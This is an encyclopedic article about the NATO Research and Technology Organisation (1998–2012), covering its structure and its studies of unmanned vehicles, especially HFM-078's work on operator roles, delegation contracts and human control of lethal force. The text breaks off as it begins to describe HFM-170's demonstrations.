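# The NATO Research and Technology Organisation (1998–2012) and its studies of autonomy and unmanned systems

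## How the RTO was formed and how it worked

NATO members did defence research together through the Research and Technology Organisation (RTO) from 1998 to 2012. The RTO had a small staff near Paris and no laboratory of its own. Governments lent it scientists and engineers, who met, compared results and wrote reports. Some of those reports dealt with military robots and uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. They include several engineering studies, a human factors report, HFM-078, on the operator's role in uninhabited vehicles, and its successor, HFM-170, on one operator supervising several vehicles. How far readers can rely on such a report depends a good deal on who chose its subject and who paid for the work.

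### Two older bodies and a slow merger

The RTO had two predecessors. One, the Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development (AGARD), was founded in 1952. It was the idea of Theodore von Kármán, an aerodynamicist who thought soldiers and scientists could do little for each other unless each understood the other's work. *The AGARD History*, by former AGARD director van der Bliek, reprints the charter, under which AGARD was to bring together the leading aerospace scientists of the NATO countries, exchange information, advise the Military Committee (NATO's senior military body) and help member nations build up their technical capacity. Expert panels on subjects such as propulsion, avionics and aerospace medicine did most of this work, largely by running symposia and lecture series.

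The Defence Research Group (DRG) had a wider field and answered to a different body, the Conference of National Armaments Directors, whose members were in charge of buying equipment for their own countries. The DRG's purpose was cooperation that might lead to new equipment. One of its study groups worked on automatic speech recognition in noisy military settings. Herman Steeneken, a member of that group, produced the first CD-ROM of calibrated military noises, which was still a standard for many speech researchers, including civilians, when the NATO Research and Technology Organization (1999) gave him an award.

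The foreword to van der Bliek's history dates the DRG to 1964, but the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *70 Years of Collaborative Science and Technology* dates it to 1967, when it took over from an earlier committee of defence research directors. The later date is probably right, since van der Bliek's own text mentions preparations for a 25th anniversary in March 1992.

By then the two bodies overlapped, and more than a thousand scientists, engineers and administrators took part in them. The Cold War was over and defence budgets were shrinking. In April 1994 AGARD's chairman, Michael Yarymovych, reported that the nations seemed to agree that NATO defence science needed a single focus. Some of AGARD's national delegates were uneasy and wanted to keep enough of the "bottom-up" practice, in which the experts proposed the work. According to van der Bliek, a joint meeting of the two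 bodies in September 1995 noted that a merger would save NATO itself little, because the nations already supplied most of the resources voluntarily. Any savings would have to come mainly from fewer parallel committees and less duplicated effort.

Writers have reasons for dating the merger to 1996, 1997 or 1998. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approved the plan on 29 July 1996. On 21 November the new Research and Technology Board held its first meeting, in Brussels, where NATO's Deputy Secretary General formally established the RTO and disbanded the DRG. In a press release of 9 December, NATO (1996) announced that the Board had taken over the responsibility and authority of both the DRG and AGARD. AGARD's own board continued until 17 April 1997, when Secretary General Javier Solana disbanded it at its last meeting, near Paris.

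Projects already under way took longer to finish. An AGARD group that began in 1996 to review new ways of controlling aircraft, such as speech and head tracking, published its findings in December 1998 as an RTO report. By then the RTO had issued its annual technical programme for 1998 under its own name, and it later gave 1998 as the year it was formed.

### The Board, the panels and the teams

The *RTO New Member Welcome Booklet* (August 2011) has the fullest short account of how the organisation and its three levels worked.

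The Research and Technology Board headed the RTO. Each nation could send up to three members, typically senior science officials at about the rank of deputy under-secretary, but had only one vote. The Board set long-term priorities, reviewed the yearly programme and reported to both the Military Committee and the armaments directors, which between them had overseen the RTO's two predecessors.

Six panels, and one group with the standing of a panel, sat below the Board. They were permanent committees that normally met twice a year and, like the Board, had up to three members and one vote per nation. A panel could also add outside experts, who had no vote. Governments were supposed to choose national members who knew the field and had enough authority at home to promise people for a project and then provide them. This authority mattered as much as expertise because the panels had no researchers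 of their own.

| Panel or group | Field |
|---|---|
| Applied Vehicle Technology (AVT) | Performance, cost and safety of vehicles, including propulsion and power |
| Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) | Health, protection and performance of people, and their fit with the machines they use |
| Information Systems Technology (IST) | Getting timely, dependable and secure information to commanders and troops |
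| System Analysis and Studies (SAS) | Operational analysis and studies of how technology affects operations |
| Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI) | Combining platforms, weapons and countermeasures into whole systems, manned and unmanned |
| Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET) | Sensors, electronic warfare, communications and navigation |
| NATO Modelling and Simulation Group (NMSG) | Simulation standards, education and technology |

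The modelling and simulation group joined later, by the end of 1999. Almost any of these bodies could study uninhabited vehicles. The SCI panel's remit explicitly included unmanned systems, the AVT panel dealt with the vehicle itself, and the HFM panel dealt with its operator. No single panel was responsible for deciding how much autonomy such a vehicle should have.

At the third level, temporary groups of national experts called technical teams did the technical work. A panel set up each team for one job. A team might spend a few days running a conference or up to three years on a research problem.

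All three levels relied on the Research and Technology Agency at Neuilly-sur-Seine, just outside Paris, which had a staff of roughly fifty in 2003. The agency organised meetings, managed the budget and published the results, but did not do the research itself.

### From proposal to published report

Government laboratories that wanted to study a subject, such as how well operators control a drone when the radio link lags, often started with an exploratory team, a small group that worked out whether the subject deserved a full study and who would join one. The next step was a written proposal to a panel. NATO STO's *AVT Briefing to Newcomers*, which dates from just after the RTO's time, describes a standard proposal form, terms of reference for longer projects and a yearly deadline of 15 August. The RTO's paperwork was probably much the same. At least four nations had to take part, which ruled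 out subjects that interested only one or two governments.

If the panel liked the idea, it recommended a lead nation and appointed one of its own members as mentor to the team. The agency gathered the proposals from all the panels into a draft programme and budget, which insiders called the Blue Book. Each March, the Board reviewed the draft for the following year. An endorsed version, the White Book, went to the Military Committee and the armaments directors, who approved its technical content, and to NATO's budget committees, which looked at the shared costs.

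Once the project was in the programme, the nations named their experts and the team could begin. Research problems usually went to a task group, which had at most three years unless the Board granted an extension. A group that followed this calendar and used all its time would finish nearly four years after the Board first saw the proposal, and it still had to get its report published. That was a long time in a field changing as quickly as unmanned aircraft in the 2000s.

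Each nation paid for its own experts, including their travel and hotels, and the country that hosted a meeting paid most of the meeting's costs. The NATO Research and Technology Organisation did have some money for individual consultants, and it ran a support programme for thirteen members, including Poland, Portugal and Turkey. The programme paid travel costs and could buy hardware or software for a joint project, up to a quarter of the project's cost.

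The form of the activity decided the form of the publication:

- A task group produced a technical report or a technical memorandum, which set out the group's joint findings.
- Symposia (a hundred people or more), specialists' meetings (usually fewer than a hundred) and workshops (generally no more than thirty) produced proceedings.
- A lecture series came with educational notes, which the agency issued before the first session.
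- An AGARDograph, which kept the old body's name, was a reference work on a single technical subject of lasting interest.

The difference matters when citing these documents because a symposium paper may represent only its authors, whom a programme committee selected, while a task group's report has the backing of several national teams.

The RTO intended its reports for a small readership. According to the RTO, a freely available report in 1999 had a print run of about 1,000 to 1,200 copies, and a classified one 300 to 400. The agency began moving its unclassified reports to CD-ROM and the web in 2000.

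The RTO's products were a network of experts, published results, demonstrations, courses and *proposed* standards, which other bodies were free to adopt or ignore. Its procedure did not end in purchases or orders. The Board could endorse a team's recommendations and have them briefed to higher NATO bodies and to governments, but its influence stopped there. So when a task group recommended that a person should approve some decision before a machine acted on it, the recommendation was advice from experts of at least four nations. It was not NATO policy, and no government had to follow it.

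The rules also shaped what the RTO studied. It took up a subject when four nations had people working on it and were willing to pay for their travel, so a gap in its coverage may reflect national budgets rather than what mattered most. Since a task group had little common money for experiments, it would tend to rely on work already under way in its members' laboratories. Such work can produce rich results, but they are hard to combine because each laboratory used its own simulator, tasks and test subjects.

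### The 2012 reform

The RTO ended as part of a much larger reform of NATO's agencies, which the allies agreed on at their Lisbon summit in 2010. NATO's *Background on Agency Reform* (2011) describes the aim as grouping the functions of fourteen agencies under procurement, support, and communications and information, with savings on overheads. Research was to have its own organisation before July 2012, made up of a Chief Scientist, an office for collaborative programmes and the existing NATO Undersea Research Centre. This organisation, the Science and Technology Organization (STO), was established on 1 July 2012.

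The biggest change was the addition of the undersea centre at La Spezia in Italy, which was renamed the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation. It gave the new organisation its own laboratory, which the RTO had lacked. The centre operates two research ships, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* page. The RTO's national members had elected their chairman from among the nations' nominees, but the Chief Scientist chairs the STO's Board and is also the senior science adviser to the North Atlantic Council.

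Much less changed for task group members. The agency near Paris became the Collaboration Support Office, but according to the vehicle panel's briefing for newcomers, task groups still lasted three years and needed at least four nations.

### Automation, autonomy and the ten-step scale

The studies of robots and uninhabited vehicles distinguish several terms that people often use interchangeably. Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do, as when an autopilot holds an aircraft at a set height. The meaning of autonomy is more disputed. In HFM-078 it is the capability to make decisions within limits that people set. A drone that flies a stored list of waypoints is heavily automated but has hardly any autonomy. It would have some autonomy if it could choose a way around a storm within an area its operator had marked out.

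In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while automation does the continuous work. For example, a supervisor enters a destination, lets the autopilot fly and steps in when something looks wrong, instead of correcting the aircraft's attitude from moment to moment with a stick. Because this leaves the supervisor's hands free, one person could be given several vehicles. However, the supervisor has to notice a problem without having been busy with the controls when it arose.

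There are many possible arrangements between full human control and full machine control, and engineers needed a way to name them. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a tidier version in 2000, which is the one most people now mean when they refer to the scale. Here it is applied to a single task, finding a new route for a drone that is heading for a storm.

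| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works out a new route and enters it, with no help from the computer |
| 2 | The computer shows all the available routes and the operator chooses |
| 3 | The computer narrows the choice to a few routes |
| 4 | The computer suggests one route |
| 5 | The computer suggests one route and flies it if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer flies its chosen route unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
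| 7 | The computer changes the route, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | The computer changes the route and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | The computer changes the route and decides whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The computer changes the route and takes no account of the operator |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the drone keeps to its old route until a person has chosen or approved a new one, which engineers call having a human in the loop. At level 6, the drone takes the new route unless a person objects. The RTO's Board handled some of its formal business in the same way. The agency e-mailed a proposal to the national members, and it was approved unless somebody objected.

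The scale applies to one decision at a time, not to a whole vehicle. The same drone might hold its height at level 10, change its route at level 5 and leave any use of weapons at level 1, so calling it "a level 6 system" means little without specifying the task. The level also does not show how much control the operator has in practice. Thirty seconds may be ample time to veto a new route when the operator is watching one aircraft, but far too little when watching four.

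## Robots and autonomous vehicles in the engineering panels

The RTO took up unmanned vehicles early, when its systems panel held a symposium on them and on "warfare automation" in Ankara on 26–28 April 1999, alongside another on upgrading old aircraft. The RTO published the proceedings of both in *Advances in Vehicle Systems Concepts and Integration* (2000), which lists 23 papers from the first. Fourteen were about aircraft, three about land vehicles and one about drone boats for disposing of sea mines. The other five covered general subjects, such as motion sensors, remote workstations and the automation of air defence.

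### Machines in service and machines on paper

The programme mixed drones that armies already flew with aircraft that nobody had built.

| Stage in 1999 | Examples from the Ankara programme |
|---|---|
| In operational use | CL-289 reconnaissance drones over Bosnia and Kosovo; the US Predator |
| Under test or trial | British land vehicles for combat engineers; an interface between an Apache helicopter and a drone; the LUNA short-range reconnaissance drone |
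| Concept or design study | Uncrewed combat aircraft, including some for supporting ground troops; hypersonic drones |

The two drones in operational use, the CL-289 and the Predator, had very little autonomy. The CL-289 flew a route its crew loaded before launch, and a pilot on the ground flew the Predator over a radio link.

A. Moshfegh and D. S. Siegel presented a paper on distributed intelligence, sensing and control for "fully autonomous agents", and the symposium's summary also mentions fully autonomous combat aircraft. These were forecasts. The closing round table discussed levels of autonomy and the time frames for reaching them, so the participants evidently did not think the higher levels had arrived.

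### Position, control and the radio link

Much of the engineering presented in Ankara dealt with how a vehicle determines its position, stays stable and communicates with its operator. These problems come before any decision about what the vehicle should do.

A paper by A. R. Stubberud and X-H. Yu covered signal processing for very small inertial sensors, which measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation. A vehicle can work out its position from these measurements without any outside signal, but small errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error *b* produces a position error of roughly ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.01 metres per second squared, puts the position off by about 18 metres after one minute and by more than 1.5 kilometres after ten. Better processing can slow this drift, but the vehicle eventually needs an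 outside reference, such as a satellite signal or a recognisable landmark, to correct its position.

In their work on stability, C. H. Houpis and S. J. Rasmussen described the design and flight test of a digital control system for an unmanned research aircraft, using quantitative feedback theory. An aircraft responds differently to the same rudder movement at different speeds, heights and weights. Engineers using this method first specify the range of responses they expect and the performance they need. They then calculate the limits the controller must meet at each frequency of movement, and shape one controller to stay within all of them. The method also has to allow for controls that affect each other, since moving the rudder makes an aircraft roll as well as turn its nose.

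Another paper, by A. Ulku, combined the design of flight control rules with hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which engineers connect real control equipment to a simulated aircraft. This lets them find many faults without losing an aircraft, but the test is only as realistic as the simulation. A controller that can keep a drone level may also pass without being able to determine whether the drone should be where it is.

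S. Baiotti and colleagues wrote a paper on radio links, which matter to autonomy because hills, distance and jamming can all cut them. Even over flat ground, a drone flying at 100 metres drops below the radio horizon of a ten-metre mast about 54 kilometres away. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the drone will do when it loses contact. It might turn back, circle until the link returns or carry on with its mission. Turning back takes simple automation, but carrying on is much harder because the vehicle may have to deal with things that nobody foresaw when planning the route.

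### Ground robots and the convoy problem

Land vehicles were a small part of the Ankara programme. H. A. Warren presented British military requirements for unmanned vehicles to support combat engineers, the soldiers who breach minefields and clear obstacles under fire. P. J. Gibson reported on British experience with such vehicles. B. Hall and J. J. Grodski described a miniature land vehicle that let its operator see and hear from a distance.

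The information technology panel held a three-day workshop, IST-052, on military ground robots that were feasible in the short term. It covered their use for reconnaissance, mine clearance, convoys, checkpoint inspection and carrying soldiers' equipment.

These tasks make different demands. A robot that looks under cars at a checkpoint can stay under remote control, because its operator is nearby and its main purpose is to keep that person away from bombs. A reconnaissance robot goes out of its operator's sight, so the radio link becomes a problem again. A mine-clearing robot can move slowly but must not miss mines. A robot that carries packs has to keep up with people on foot over rough ground, and it is of limited use if one of them has to steer it the whole way.

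Convoys seem the easiest case for automation because a person drives the first truck and the others follow. The automated trucks don't have to find a route or judge whether a road is passable, but working out how they should follow is difficult.

Start with the distance between two trucks. If the leader brakes hard, the follower needs time to react and may also have weaker brakes. The smallest safe gap is

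gap = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*₂) − *v*²/(2*b*₁)

where *v* is the speed of both trucks, *τ* is the follower's reaction time, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the braking rates of the leader and the follower. The formula assumes that the follower brakes no harder than the leader. Take a speed of 50 km/h, a reaction time of half a second, and braking rates of 6 metres per second squared for the leader and 4 for a heavily loaded follower. The reaction time accounts for about 7 metres and the weaker brakes for another 8, so the trucks need to be at least 15 metres apart.

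Suppose the convoy slows down for a bend and keeps the same spacing. The simplest way to follow is to steer straight at the truck in front, which a camera or laser scanner can track, but the follower then cuts the corner. If the leader drives round a circle of radius *R* and the follower always points at it from a distance *d* behind, the follower settles into a smaller circle of radius √(*R*² − *d*²). On a bend with a radius of 30 metres and a spacing of 15 metres (ignoring the length of the trucks), the second truck drives about 4 metres inside the leader's path. A third truck, which steers at the second, drives nearly 9 metres inside the leader's path and is probably off the road.

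In a better method, the leader records its path and sends it to the others, so that each truck steers along the leader's track instead of towards the vehicle in front. This prevents corner-cutting, but each truck must know its position to within a fraction of a metre, and an ordinary satellite receiver of the early 2000s could be wrong by several metres. Receivers close together share much of the same error, so their positions relative to each other are more accurate. Trees, buildings and jamming can block the signal, and the truck must then rely on its inertial sensors, which drift.

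Even if a truck copies the leader's path perfectly, the road may no longer be clear. A child may step out behind the first truck, or a civilian car may pull into the gap. The second truck then needs to detect the obstacle, decide whether to stop and, in the case of the car, avoid following it instead of the leader. Dust and rain make these tasks harder. A convoy on a closed road therefore needs little more than accurate tracking, but one on a public road needs much of what a driverless car needs.

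Driverless vehicles were still limited at the time. In March 2004 the US defence research agency, DARPA, held a 142-mile desert race for them. No vehicle finished, and the best covered a little over 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a different desert course of 132 miles, but the teams received the route as a list of satellite coordinates, and the vehicles did not have to deal with ordinary traffic.

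### Cost and integration

The Ankara organisers also asked whether real experience showed that unmanned vehicles saved money, as theoretical studies had forecast. According to the NATO Research and Technology Organization, the participants could not yet give a clear answer and needed more practical experience, much better data and a good deal more analysis.

The panel discussion at the parallel symposium on upgrading aircraft did conclude that upgrades were economical, since developing a new aircraft cost at least ten times as much. That comparison was easier to make because air forces had been upgrading aircraft for decades. An unmanned vehicle saves the weight and cost of a cockpit, but it needs a ground station, a radio link and people to run them. In 1999 few armed forces had operated enough drones to know whether they saved money overall.

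The symposium's summary was more critical about how unmanned vehicles would fit in with the forces around them. It said that the requirements for this integration, and for interoperability (the ability of different nations' equipment to work together), "probably do not yet receive sufficient attention". The criticism seems fair, because a national programme can meet all its own requirements and still produce a drone whose pictures an allied headquarters cannot receive.

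More autonomy complicates this further. One nation's drone might wait for approval before changing its route, while another's changes course and reports afterwards. A commander who sends both through the same airspace has to know which drone does which, and so does the pilot of any helicopter nearby. Besides having compatible radios, the two operators would have to agree on what each drone was allowed to do without approval.

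The panels returned to integration in the following decade with AVT-146, a symposium in Florence in May 2007 on platforms and system integration for unmanned air, land and sea vehicles. The systems panel's SCI-144 study, *Integration of Systems with Varying Levels of Autonomy*, followed in September 2008.

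## HFM-078: the human operator's role in uninhabited vehicles

The Human Factors and Medicine panel asked what people should still do as vehicles became more capable, while the engineering panels worked on keeping the vehicles stable and in contact. In October 2002 it held a symposium in Warsaw on the role of humans in intelligent and automated systems. Its task group HFM-078 focused on uninhabited military vehicles, with experts from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because women also serve, the group wrote "uninhabited" instead of "unmanned" where it could.

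The group settled its scope at a workshop in Leiden in June 2003. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006) lists the five subjects that came out of the workshop: theory, networks of vehicles, cooperative automation, controls and displays, and the fit between people and automation. The group later added a chapter on military scenarios, and an introduction and a summary brought the report to eight chapters. The US Air Force Research Laboratory issued the first and last chapters in September 2006, and the RTO published the full report in 2007.

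Draper and van Breda (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the successor group's report, call HFM-078 a comprehensive review of human factors issues in uninhabited vehicles. It mostly collected existing theories, design proposals and experiments, so its conclusions are only as strong as the individual studies behind them, and some rest only on the experts' judgment.

### Delegation by contract

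The group's main proposal was delegation, in which an operator gives the automation a task with instructions and limits, as an officer does with a subordinate. Armies have always depended on subordinates who are intelligent and capable but remain under command. The group wanted uninhabited vehicles to have the same qualities, and reasoned that delegation would also be the easiest way for people to work with them.

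The group's own account of automation shows a weakness in the analogy. A lieutenant usually understands the purpose of an order and notices when events have overtaken it, but software can be "brittle", meaning that its designers fix the rules early on and it cannot cope with a situation they did not foresee. The operator therefore has to set limits that guard against much of what a lieutenant would avoid through common sense.

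Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT) is a method for setting those limits. Robert Taylor, a British member of the group, and his colleagues first developed it for a computer assistant in a fighter cockpit. The pilot agrees a "contract" with the computer for each task, at one of six levels.

| PACT level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, under command | Nothing | Everything |
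| 1, at call | Gives advice when asked | Decides and acts |
| 2, advisory | Gives advice without being asked | Decides and acts |
| 3, in support | Gives advice, then acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless the operator revokes the action | Can revoke the action |
| 5, automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

Suppose a reconnaissance drone may meet unknown missile batteries. Before take-off, its operator sets the task of staying out of missile range to level 4. The contract lets the drone leave its planned route by up to 20 kilometres, but it must stay in its assigned airspace and keep enough fuel to get home. When the drone detects a battery's radar, it works out a detour, shows it to the operator with the reason, waits 15 seconds and turns. If every detour would break a limit, it must ask the operator. Firing at the battery is a separate task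 with its own contract.

The 15-second wait is a problem, though, because a missile travelling at a kilometre a second covers 15 kilometres in that time. A sensible operator might therefore put this task at level 5 instead. The operator would then no longer decide on the detour, and their only authority over it would come from having written the contract. Draper and colleagues accept this kind of arrangement, holding that people can delegate responsibility for a task to a computer but keep authority and accountability for the delegation.

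### A machine that shares the supervising

With PACT, someone still has to choose the contracts and monitor the results. To reduce this work, the group proposed the artificial cognitive unit (ACU), a program that would do part of the supervision. Unlike an ordinary autopilot, an ACU would keep track of the mission and work out what to do next. Its abilities would partly overlap with the operator's, so either could take over a task when the other was busy.

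Meitinger and Schulte (2009), in *Human-UAV Co-operation Based on Artificial Cognition*, describe a working version. It interprets sensor data, picks the goals that matter in that situation, plans actions to reach them and sends out the instructions. In one example, a drone with no task detects that a teammate has two targets to destroy. It offers to take one because balancing the workload is one of its standing goals. Machines can easily compare workloads by counting each other's tasks, but estimating how busy a human teammate is takes a more elaborate model.

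In a second example, a drone was flying home within range of a missile battery that had shut down but could restart at any moment. The drone could fly away from the battery or follow a route home that ignored it, but neither option would both keep it safe and get it home. It switched between the two as the danger changed and got home by a path that roughly served both goals. A specialised route-planning program would have found a better path, but the drone did not have one.

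Meitinger and Schulte then had five experienced military aircrew fly simulated attack missions with either one or three of these drones. They expected three to be too many. Average workload, measured with a standard questionnaire, ranged from 31% to 56% across the set-ups. Going from one drone to three added about 13 percentage points, and changing the person's own role from attacking the target to suppressing air defences added about as much.

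The result is encouraging, but the experiment had only five participants and no comparison with drones that lacked an ACU, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ACU. The aircrew also wanted the drones to send fewer messages and perform their tasks better.

### Hollnagel's layers of control

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who studied safety in complex systems, objected to starting from levels of automation, which treat each task separately. Handing over one task changes the others, because an operator who gives the flying to an autopilot now has to watch the autopilot. Hollnagel preferred to start with what the operator and the machine have to achieve together, and to ask whether the pair stays in control. His Extended Control Model has four layers, all active at once:

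- Tracking is the moment-to-moment correction that holds an aircraft at its height and heading.
- Regulating covers short manoeuvres, such as a turn to avoid another aircraft.
- Monitoring compares the flight with the plan, for example by checking whether there is enough fuel.
- Targeting sets the goals, and changes them when the situation does.

When ice builds up on an aircraft's wings, a pilot flying by hand may feel the controls change and suspect the cause. An autopilot compensates without alerting the pilot until it no longer can, and the pilot then has to take over an aircraft in a bad state with little warning. On a scale of automation levels, the autopilot does its one task perfectly. But in Hollnagel's model, automating the tracking layer has removed information that the monitoring layer needed, and the designer has to restore it, perhaps with a display of how much the autopilot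 is compensating.

Hollnagel's objection is useful for designing a control station but less useful for writing a rule about a single decision. A government that wants a person to approve every weapon release can state that requirement exactly using a level of automation, but not using a model of overlapping layers.

### Autonomous control levels and swarms

The group also described ten "autonomous control levels", which rank what the software aboard an aircraft can do, unlike the ten-step scale of automation. In the US Defense Department's version, level 1 is remote guidance. An aircraft at level 2 can diagnose its own faults, at level 3 it adapts to failures and flying conditions, and at level 4 it replans its route. The higher levels describe groups of aircraft, which coordinate at level 5, replan their tactics at level 6, pursue tactical goals at level 7, distribute control among themselves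 at level 8 and pursue strategic goals at level 9. Level 10 is a fully autonomous swarm.

The scale mixes the quality of a vehicle's decisions with its ability to work in a group. A lone drone could not rank above level 4 however good its decisions were, while a swarm whose members followed a few simple rules could rank near the top.

The group discussed coordinating drones with "digital pheromones", based on the strength of electrical fields, much as ants coordinate by laying chemical trails. In a computer simulation, a swarm using these did significantly better than drones that were not a swarm. But there was virtually no research on how an operator would interact with an autonomous swarm, according to notes on HFM-078 in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Robots Underpinning Future NATO Operations* (2018).

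### Who decides to use force

The group's firmest conclusion was that a person must make the final decision to engage a target. It argued that an autonomous machine would have great difficulty telling enemies from civilians, because many of the enemies NATO forces then faced wore no uniform, drove ordinary vehicles and mixed with civilians. It also argued that computers do not understand what they process, so they cannot appreciate what lethal force does or judge whether an attack is worth its consequences. Its third argument was that law and military command require someone to be accountable for a killing, and a machine cannot be.

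The introduction adds the view of Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who had commanded British forces in the 2003 Iraq war. He expected international law to reject robotic warfare, and thought that winning over a local population needed "emotional connectivity" with the battlefield.

The difficulty of recognising targets justifies caution in certain places and at certain times, but not the group's claim that *any* autonomous system will remain dependent on human targeting decisions. A missile battery in a desert is much easier to identify than a fighter in a market, and recognition gets easier as sensors and software improve. Accountability is a stronger reason because it would still apply if the machine recognised targets perfectly, but it does not establish when the person has to decide.

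In the group's own example, an operator could send a swarm of drones to loiter over an area and destroy any missile batteries they found, instead of giving them the batteries' positions. Draper and colleagues say that the swarm would be acting within the responsibility its operator had given it. A person would be accountable for this delegation, but nobody would look at each battery before the drones attacked. The example breaks the group's rule if the final decision to engage has to be about a particular target, but if approving a type of target and an area beforehand is enough, the rule permits a good deal of autonomy.

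Taylor had co-written the introduction, but in a separate 2006 paper he raised the practical difficulties that people are unreliable supervisors of automation and that communications fail. A rule that depends on a person watching and approving may not work if the person is inattentive or out of contact.

The group reasonably replied that an aircraft should have enough autonomy to keep flying and continue its mission when jamming or sunspots disrupt the communications link, but only within its rules of engagement. In the group's example, the aircraft may use force only if its operator has authorised it, so a drone that loses contact before it has permission keeps flying but does not fire. The target may escape, and an enemy who knows the rule has good reason to jam the link, but the decision to use force stays with a person.

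The group's response to unreliable supervision is much weaker. It wanted displays that let operators assess a situation independently and see the reasons for a computer's recommendation. It also wanted operators to take an active part by confirming the system's status or starting sequences themselves, and to practise manual skills regularly. These measures are sensible, but the group's conclusions give no figure for how often operators catch a computer's mistakes with them in place.

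How well an operator protects against mistakes depends heavily on how many wrong targets they catch. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets and ten are wrong. An operator who catches nine in ten of the wrong targets will let one through, while an operator who catches three in ten will let seven through. Both are in the loop and accountable, but the second is not much of a safeguard. An operator who sees the target through the same narrow camera view as the computer may also make the same mistake. The group made a good case that a person should answer for the use of force, but it did not show that the person's approval would be reliable enough to protect civilians.

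### From two operators per aircraft to one for four

The wish to reduce the number of operators was a competing concern. By Taylor's figures, one Predator took two operators, and the aim was for one operator to control four aircraft, an eightfold reduction in operators per aircraft.

Moving from two operators per aircraft to one operator for four aircraft would cut the attention available to each aircraft from 120 operator-minutes an hour to 15. If the crews were fully busy to begin with, automation would have to take over at least seven-eighths of the work, and probably more, since keeping track of four aircraft adds work of its own. The group warned that automation does not necessarily reduce workload and may increase it, because supervising can take more mental effort than flying by hand.

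Besides the average workload, the operator has to handle aircraft that need attention at the same time. If each of the four aircraft needs the operator's full attention a tenth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time. If each needs it a fifth of the time, the figure rises to 18%. Real emergencies often coincide more than random ones would, because the same storm or jamming can affect all four aircraft.

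HFM-078 included some evidence that one person could handle several vehicles. According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization, it cited a study in which operators managed 8 to 12 missiles that could change targets in flight, but did worse with 16. These numbers don't apply to a Predator, which needs much more supervision than a missile because it has to search, film and return. In another missile experiment, participants became absorbed in answering chat messages, although they had been told to put urgent retargeting first and the messages last. In a further study, operators reported a lower workload when sound cues were added to a visual display.

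In March 2012, during the RTO's last year, *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) reported that armed forces had not yet achieved the aim of having one operator control several robots.

### Handing over control

A drone can stay in the air for longer than a person can concentrate, so operators have to hand it over. One crew may relieve another at the same control station or pass the aircraft to a different one. Control may also change hands when the task changes. Some tactical drones had one operator for take-off and landing and another for the rest of the flight. With a long-distance link, a delay of more than a second rules out the immediate feedback that manual flying needs.

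The group regarded handover as one of the riskiest parts of a flight. If the two control stations' settings, software or encryption don't match, each crew may believe that the other has control. Even when the equipment works, the new operator doesn't yet know what is going on. One of the studies in HFM-078 found that controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes on duty. Short shifts reduce fatigue but require more handovers. If a drone changes operators every two hours instead of every eight, the time it spends with operators in their first five minutes on duty rises from 15 minutes a day to an hour.

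Draper and colleagues recommended that crews plan each handover before the mission, follow a tested checklist and train for it regularly. The incoming operator should understand the situation at least as well as the outgoing one, and ideally well enough to predict what will happen next. The group also called for common standards for control stations. Most aircraft cockpits arrange airspeed, altitude and heading in the same "T", which helps pilots change aircraft. Drone makers had no such convention, so operators had to learn each station almost from scratch.

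### No common theory, and later NATO work

The group acknowledged that nobody had produced an integrated theory of how to combine people and automation, and called this a "wicked" problem, meaning one without a simple solution. Its report instead described several separate schemes, including the PACT contracts, the autonomous control levels and a four-step scale of authority (manual, permission, veto and autonomous). It also described Hollnagel's model, which cast doubt on starting from such scales at all. A designer could learn a lot from HFM-078 about what might go wrong, but would not find a method for deciding how best to divide the work between people and automation in a new vehicle.

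SAS-097, a study by the RTO's successor, the STO, drew heavily on HFM-078. It ran from January 2012 to January 2015 and reported in 2018. Its Czech editors condensed long stretches of HFM-078 into notes with page references, on subjects such as handover, trust, ACUs and time delays. The notes made the material easier to find but did not update it. For instance, the remark that there was virtually no research on operators and swarms described the field as it stood more than ten years earlier.

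HFM-078 had worried mostly about operators who trust automation too much, but SAS-097 also described users who often trusted it too little to benefit from it. Some SAS-097 members had worked with Italian and German fire brigades on rescue robots, one of which went on a real mission in Mirandola, Italy, in 2012. The NATO Science and Technology Organization reports that users tended to ignore or switch off advanced autonomous functions unless they were completely confident in them, but readily accepted a more modest aid that adjusted the robot's tracks to the ground.

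SAS-097 was less definite about responsibility than HFM-078. Its introduction suggests that full autonomy, which it describes as arriving in self-driving cars, would require changes to the accepted principle of human decision and responsibility in the chain of command. Elsewhere it lists the French Army's priorities for robots, which include keeping a person in the loop for lethal decisions.

The Human Factors and Medicine panel returned to the question in HFM-322, on "meaningful human control" of systems based on artificial intelligence. People who use that phrase generally mean that a person's approval is not enough unless the person has the information, the time and the real ability to refuse. This is close to the difficulty Taylor raised in 2006.

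## HFM-170: one operator supervising several vehicles

HFM-078 gave the Human Factors and Medicine panel a long list of problems but few tested solutions. Its successor, HFM-170, worked from 2008 to 2011 on the narrower subject of one operator supervising several vehicles, and its report came out in December 2012.

The group had in mind vehicles that could make some decisions without consulting the operator or the mission plan. An operator supervising several of them has to judge quickly whether each decision makes sense and how it affects the rest of the mission. Draper and van Breda wanted guidelines for designing the controls to be ready before NATO countries bought such vehicles in large numbers, when the guidelines could have the most effect.

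### Fifteen demonstrations in eight countries

The panel told the group to collaborate more closely than usual and to show working technology instead of discussing research papers. The group got no extra money for this. Its members also faced conflicting schedules and international restrictions, and had research programmes to complete at home. They therefore built the group's programme from demonstrations already planned in their own countries.

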